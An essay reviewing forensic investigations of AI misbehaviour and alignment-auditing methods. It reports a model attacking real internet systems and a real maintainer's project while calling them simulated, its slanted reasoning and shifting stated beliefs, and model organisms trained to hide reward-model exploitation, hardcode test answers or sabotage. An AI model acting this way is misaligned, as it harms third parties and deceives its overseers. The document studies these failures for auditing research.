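When the model wrote that there was some chance of harm, often as a hedge such as "10% chance", the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it retracted this and wrote that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 percent. At action 81, for example, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When pressed, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

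Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. That is right if the model had a settled belief, but it may have had no stable estimate, only a tendency to produce whichever number suited the question.

### What changed the model's actions?

If the model acted as it did because it thought the network was simulated, evidence that the network was real should have made it stop. The researchers tested this by editing tool outputs at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the plan, then resampling the next five turns. Some edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and others added signs of a fake one.

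Showing the model signs of a real system at action 67 increased how often it wrote that the internet might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent of runs, but hardly changed its behaviour. The model took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs from that point whichever evidence it saw, and in 74 to 89 percent of runs from action 58. In one case, it wrote that a site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

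This result counts most against the July account. If the stated belief can change so much without affecting the actions, the actions probably didn't depend on it. Some doubt remains, because a statement that the internet *might* be real is compatible with a belief that a simulation is more likely. When the researchers added a question after the resampled turns, the share of answers acknowledging a real impact rose only from 10 to 17 percent, with wide and overlapping error bars.

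A blunter edit did work. The researchers added a line to a tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service or a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It would have had no reason to look if its choices didn't depend on whether the target was real. They seem to have depended on this, but the model seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop. The philosophers' distinction between belief and acceptance fits quite well here, because the model treated "this is a simulation" as good enough to act on without settling whether it was true.

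The model's written reasoning hints at the same attitude in five places, where it met signs of a real network and noted that its next step would work whether or not the network was real. None of these concerned a harmful action, so they support this reading only weakly. The model also never ran a systematic test to find out where it was.

The method alone doesn't fully explain why the milder edits failed, because it gave a clearer answer for Claude Opus 4.7. In one of the other incidents, that model had attacked a real company and had written openly that its target was real. It took some action against the target in 69 percent of runs, and adding a registration record for an established business barely changed this, to 67 percent. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages and data. A firmer note from the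 user stopped the actions altogether. Opus 4.7's actions seem to have depended on whether it thought it had permission.

#### Reminders that wore off

The researchers suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. They tested this by inserting a user message, at different distances before a harmful action, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 55, 45 and 40 percent when one, two and three of its own turns came after the reminder.

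Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it examined closely. The design of the experiment may explain part of it. If the turns after the inserted reminder came from the original run, which had no reminder, then the model appears in the edited log to have already ignored an instruction, and it may continue to do so. Having the model regenerate those turns with the reminder in place would show how much of the fading this explains. Either way, the result suggests a cause that has little to do with what the model believed about the network.

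### What did the activations add?

The researchers used two tools. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in text. The template lens (T-lens) scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary writing. The researchers treated an idea as meaningful evidence when it appeared in the output of both tools.

The T-lens gave raised scores to words that express uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6 percent of tokens in sentences where the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in matched control sentences. The model had written no such words. In a 30-token sentence, the difference amounts to about one more token with raised scores for these words.

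The model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real, although nothing in the neighbouring text did.

In one of these examples, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description mentioned a "real Stripe Checkout page". Stripe is an actual payment company, so "real" could mean that the model recognised the genuine service, or that a proper checkout page had loaded instead of an error message. Some descriptions are less ambiguous, such as one stating that the network was real. But the NLA itself might have recognised the names of real services, as it might recognise a famous benchmark.

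Anthropic does not report how often the NLA mentions reality when a model really is working on a simulated network, so a comparison run would help. The 44 cases would be good evidence of an unspoken doubt if the rate there were 2 percent of actions, but they would not be evidence of one if it were also 19 percent.

The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They looked for descriptions suggesting that the model was rationalizing, such as "building a justification for continuing". They counted an answer only if at least three of five sampled sets of descriptions contained ten or more tokens with such a signal, and 103 answers, about 4 percent, met this threshold.

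The researchers point out that these can be read as harmless. In such an answer, the model is writing an argument that it is in a simulation, and it would probably continue the task afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, because NLAs can produce false claims and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. It says the results weakly suggest that the model was less sure than it sounded. The researchers did not report trying to change the activations. Steering the model towards "this is real" at action 67 would have tested whether stronger doubt could have stopped it.

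### A model that stopped by itself

The same investigation covered an internal research model of roughly equal ability, which had also accidentally had internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. Its target machine shut down automatically during the task. The model searched for it, reached the public internet and used about 50,000 tokens to test whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. Much later, after breaking into an outside system, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

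The model's correction in the logged run was mostly luck. When the researchers restarted the run from the moment the model recognized the truth and let it continue for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of reruns. This makes the plain reading of the log, that the model acted on an honest mistake and corrected itself once it saw the truth, much less convincing.

How lucky this was depends on whether the model's decisions about stopping were independent of one another. If every further block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time, since $1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 0.43$. If its decisions were strongly correlated, a run that didn't stop early might never have stopped. The researchers say they don't know which is closer to the truth.

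Evidence did affect this model's behaviour. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one lowered the rate of backing off to zero. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, the model always backed off if the opening stated that the situation was real and never if it stated that the situation was simulated. The model backed off 14 percent of the time after a neutral opening and 5.5 percent of the time without any inserted text, so a little of the effect might come from the insertion itself.

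Another edit revealed a cause that no reading of the model's beliefs would have shown. The researchers added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. When they restarted the run from the point where the model's target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When they restarted it from the later point where the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of runs. This suggests that the model originally kept going partly because nobody had offered it an acceptable way to stop.

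The model's judgement of the evidence was also biased, though less severely than Mythos 5's. A fresh copy of the model, shown the observations from the testing period separately, judged 66 percent of them real. In its reasoning during the run, the model called 31 percent real, 38 percent simulated and 24 percent ambiguous. When the researchers replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time, so the original mistake was not a rare outcome.

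It was also more willing to admit the problem. When investigators told it that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one, and asked whether that was biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer. In 28 percent of answers, it went on to conclude that the environment was real. The question is leading, and models often agree with criticism, but Mythos 5 admitted any bias in only about 23 percent of answers when asked about it right after committing to its plan.

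The researchers found one consistent sign of rationalization in the research model's activations. It appeared in the NLA output from the original run, after the model had established that its internet access was real and while it was still finding reasons to continue. They found no other evidence in the model's reasoning that it was concealing uncertainty.

They also asked it 300 times whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Ten of the 210 had a stable signal of rationalization. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop.

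This comparison is the kind of control that the Mythos 5 readings lack, but the comparison set may be too small to provide much evidence. Anthropic does not say how many answers it contained. If it was the 15 answers left over from the 225, a signal that occurs in 10 of every 210 answers would be missing from all 15 by chance about 48 percent of the time. The set would need at least 62 answers to bring that chance below 5 percent.

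### Which evidence deserves the most trust?

The researchers say they trust the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because people have the most experience interpreting them. They are less certain about resampling and the activation tools, whose results depend on details of the set-up and leave more room for interpretation.

This order is strange after such a case, because taking the written reasoning at face value produced the account Anthropic had to withdraw. The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

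Investigators overturned the July account by comparing the same output inside and outside the run, the same question asked privately and openly, and the same log with and without a warning. Anthropic makes a similar point about comparisons elsewhere in the assessment. Other language models graded most of the outputs, and nobody could check all of the grades by hand. The researchers therefore have the most confidence in results that compare grades between conditions, such as those from resampling, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

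Experience with the newer tools may change the order. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) describes a growing need for forensic investigation of misaligned behaviour and says that such inquiries "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". He also says that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Investigators who use the methods trusted most in September may therefore have less written reasoning to examine next time, whether or not the tools for reading activations are ready to replace those methods.

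### Where might the habit have come from?

None of this explains why Mythos 5 was so quick to think it was in a simulation. The researchers searched its training and found no single root cause, but they found cases in which the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was only simulated. These cases made up about 0.025 percent of its training episodes and came mainly from computer tasks in which a fault made the intended solution unavailable.

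In those tasks the model was right that it was in a simulation. A model trained largely in artificial environments may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, which would be reasonable during training but not afterwards. But the behaviour became rarer as training continued, so the researchers doubt that training rewarded it directly.

An experiment supports a different contributing cause, an omission from training. In the final training of Mythos 5, Anthropic left out a few environments that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. For the experiment, it took a version saved midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more severely biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.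 The result helps explain the model's general tendency, but it can't show that different training would have changed this particular run.

### A second incident and a second team

At about the same time, Mythos 5 did something similar in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by someone unconnected with the test. In August, AISI researchers said they were not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*.

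The full investigation followed in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used compaction to change the information available to the model. They had the log summarised just before the model submitted its code, added facts to the summary, and either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer. After compaction, a model normally has only the summary as a record of its past, so added facts look like information from earlier in the run and are less awkward than a line inserted into a finished log.

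The added facts suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. With about four of them, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. With only 25 samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent.

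Two teams, editing different runs in different ways, found that Mythos 5's statements about what was real could change while its actions stayed the same. The British results also suggest an explanation other than concealment. Across the models tested, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A direct question makes the model consider something it may never have considered during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they did not test this.

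The researchers have firmer evidence that the model's reasoning was slanted. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the answers of several models. Mythos 5 used them most. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless but neutral reasoning should have produced some errors in the other direction.

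Other models also acted in ways that didn't match what they said. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result again depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models: Mythos 5 and two versions of Claude Opus.

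All of these reruns took place in a simulation, so a model that concluded it was in one was correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. The same problem affects the apparent improvement in newer Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the two organisations over whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. AISI's researchers observed that Opus 5.5 wrote more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. Anthropic's experiment with additional training environments favours better training as the explanation, at least for biased reasoning, but both explanations could be true.

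METR is to examine both sets of transcripts independently. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, relies only on an August risk report and does not test the findings about these runs. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can now repeat the reading of the log, but checking the edits requires access to the model, and checking the activations requires its weights.

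## How often do such audits find the right cause when it is known?

Anthropic's September account of the Mythos 5 run replaced the July one, but nobody can check either against what the model represented when it acted. Even if an explanation of a real incident passes every available test, that doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong.

To measure how often audits are wrong, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can create such a case by training a model to have a particular flaw, then asking investigators who don't know the flaw to find it. The trained model is called a model organism, and the exercise is called an auditing game.

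### A model trained to exploit its grader

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues built the best-known auditing game in 2025. It concerns reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover the motive behind behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes, not just report the behavior.

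*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier versions of the game also relied crucially on access to the training data. Outside investigators of a commercial model seldom have that access.

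People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer, but the AI agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) can start afresh as often as researchers like. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. If each agent's chance of success were independent of the others', at least one in a group of ten would have been right about 75 percent of the time. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or some correct findings were lost when the system combined them. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

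### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of the game based on Claude 3.5 Haiku to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on ordinary text, without the invented documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different combinations of tools. The agent won only if its report established that the model had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon.

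Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

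Simple searching worked well when agents had only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the data from later stages, where they expected to find the cause.

The NLA's success also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The team used that later layer in its general tests, so an investigator who followed that practice would probably have missed the motive.

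The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. This is not a problem for an auditor looking for a lasting flaw, but it would matter for explaining a single recipe. The NLA might link chocolate to reward models from its own knowledge, even if that link played no part in the model's writing of the recipe.

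### When do internal tools beat plain questioning?

Because a single game can favour a particular tool by accident, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained all the versions not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions.

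An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished by naming ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the results across all the models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
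| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. In each, a second model generated a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use activations helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. For these models, the tools raised the agents' average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models with the stronger training, agents with such tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents without them. Steering models towards honesty made the agents' results worse because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

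In one group of models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with an SAE. It found the bias in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. Having the model write the user's next message exposed the behaviour, because the imagined users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

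The agents did not always reach the right conclusion when they had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. Its SAE features suggested competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hardcoded answers.

Activation oracles have done better on models trained to keep secrets. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report that their oracles beat the best methods that don't use the model's internals on two of three tasks. The best of those methods was to have the model finish a user message beginning "The secret is...".

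#### What the tools pick up

A tool that reads activations may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by planting yes-or-no rules in 720 small models. For example, a model might be given ten details about a car, including its colour and horsepower, and decide whether to buy it using a rule that depends on only one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and others learned to cite details that the rule did not use. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

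An agent that read the explanations predicted 81.8 percent of decisions correctly when the explanations were true, more than with any internal tool. When they were false, it got 73.1 percent right, below the 75 percent it got from the ten decisions alone. With the best internal tool in that case, which used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each detail would change the decision, the agent reached 78.7 percent. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

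For the car models, Zhong and colleagues examined what made a tool score some details higher than others. Knowing whether the rule used a detail explained an extra 56 percent of the variation in the best gradient method's scores, but at most about 2 percent for the logit lens and SAEs. The logit lens scores depended much more on which detail was being scored. The lens could show that the model had registered the car's colour, but could show little about whether the colour affected the decision.

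The study also proves a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the listed information, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

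The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond everything else the investigator has. If $I$ is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If $I$ is zero, the tool can add nothing, however convincing its output looks. A benchmark therefore needs a strong baseline without the tool. Otherwise, the tool may get credit for information that was available without it.

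#### Innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would report one where none exists. In a test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless controls. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a 25 percent chance of clearing both controls.

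### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. In the secret-word game, for example, an investigator can look at the start of the model's reply for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the business-plan conversation, the concepts "job", "founder" and "approval" would all be active, but none would stand out because they all appear in the log.

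Zhong and colleagues reply that failures are still informative, because a tool that does poorly on a simple planted rule is unlikely to do better in a harder audit. This is reasonable, but they used ready-made SAEs, which may have lacked features for rules that the models learned after the SAEs were trained. Such SAEs could do better on habits that a model acquired in ordinary training. The argument also gives no reason to trust a tool that succeeds only on planted flaws.

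Researchers can avoid the problem by studying natural behaviour and establishing its causes by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did this for their quiz, in which oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not help Claude Opus 4.8. Changing the number of tool uses or the tokens allowed per use made no difference either. In every setting they tried on one model, the AUROC stayed within 0.012 of the transcript-only score.

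They also questioned whether investigators need NLAs to think of possible causes. They described four puzzling behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 put faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts to explain the Russian replies, while Opus 4.5 did so in three. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an investigator should ask a strong model for its guesses before crediting an internal tool with a discovery.

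### From a flawed model to one reply

An auditor looking for a lasting flaw can question the model in thousands of new conversations. But finding the flaw does not show that it caused the response at turn 61. A model trained to flatter people might call a business plan ready because it missed the problem with the forecast, rather than to flatter the user.

Tests with planted hints come closer to checking explanations of a single answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes one that uses decoders much like activation oracles. The model under study could not name prime numbers such as the 9,950th from memory, but answered correctly when the user supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". Asking the model whether it had used a shortcut did not reveal that it had, but the decoders could detect this from its activations.

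But the decoders took activations from the user's message, which contained the hint, so they could have output "yes" just because they detected a shortcut in the text. A harder test would include hints that the model processed but did not need.

A probe can also detect a hint without showing that the hint affected the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) examined cases where a model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning still identified the answer the hint had suggested with more than 86 percent accuracy for the Qwen and Gemma models.

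*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) labels a hint's influence directly, as influential or not, based on the difference between the model's answer probabilities with and without the hint. The researchers then train a probe to predict this label from the activation at the answer letter, so the probe needs only the run with the hint.

As intentionallydense points out in *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, even this kind of probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Hints may change answers to hard questions more often than to easy ones, so the probe might only be detecting difficulty. To check, researchers can train another probe on activations from the same questions without hints. If it predicts equally well which answers a hint will change, the original probe's accuracy does not show that it detects the hint's effect.

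Good results with hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions. Their own quiz covers more varied causes, but its main transcripts were 400 to 8,000 characters long, which is a few pages at most and much shorter than a sixty-turn conversation about a business plan.

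### Designing a fair test

A fair test for long conversations could start with several hundred sixty-turn logs. In each one, researchers would insert a sentence, such as the remark at turn 48 about quitting a job, at a randomly chosen turn. They would then rerun the conversation from that turn many times, with and without the sentence, to measure how much it changes the rate of the final response. Using the quiz's thresholds, they would count the sentence as a cause if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no real effect if it changed by 15 points or less. They would leave out cases in between.

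Each log would also need decoys, which are sentences as striking as the real cause that make little difference to the response. The same sentence should be a cause in some conversations and a decoy in others. Otherwise, investigators could score well by learning that certain kinds of remarks, such as those about jobs, usually matter. Some logs should contain only decoys, to measure false alarms.

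The investigators should not know how many causes there are or where to look. They should fix their layers, thresholds and questions in advance, as they would with a probe.

The researchers could then divide the investigators into groups:

- people and strong language models that read only the log;
- investigators who also have tools for reading activations;
- investigators who have the log and a limited number of reruns;
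- investigators who have all of these.

The test must limit reruns because an investigator could otherwise repeat the researchers' own experiment. The limit also helps measure a tool's practical value, since testing sixty turns with 100 replies each takes 6,000 replies, while testing only the five turns that a tool picks out takes 500. If readers of the log found the right cause half the time and a tool raised this to 60 percent, the test would need about 390 conversations per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

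This design would show which sentence mattered, but not which internal state it acted through. To test that, researchers could plant the cause in the activations, as Lindsey did when he added the concept of bread. They would add a vector for "the user wants approval" at turn 48, keep the text of turns 49 to 60 fixed, and check that the vector changes the reply at turn 61. The decoys would be vectors of the same length that don't change the reply. Investigators who read only the log would have no evidence of the planted vector except the reply.

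The other investigators would need the altered activations, because an ordinary replay of the log would not include the vector. An artificial vector might also be easier to detect than a state the model produced itself. To make it harder to detect, the researchers could take the vector from real conversations with founders who wanted approval, and keep it within the range normally seen in such conversations.
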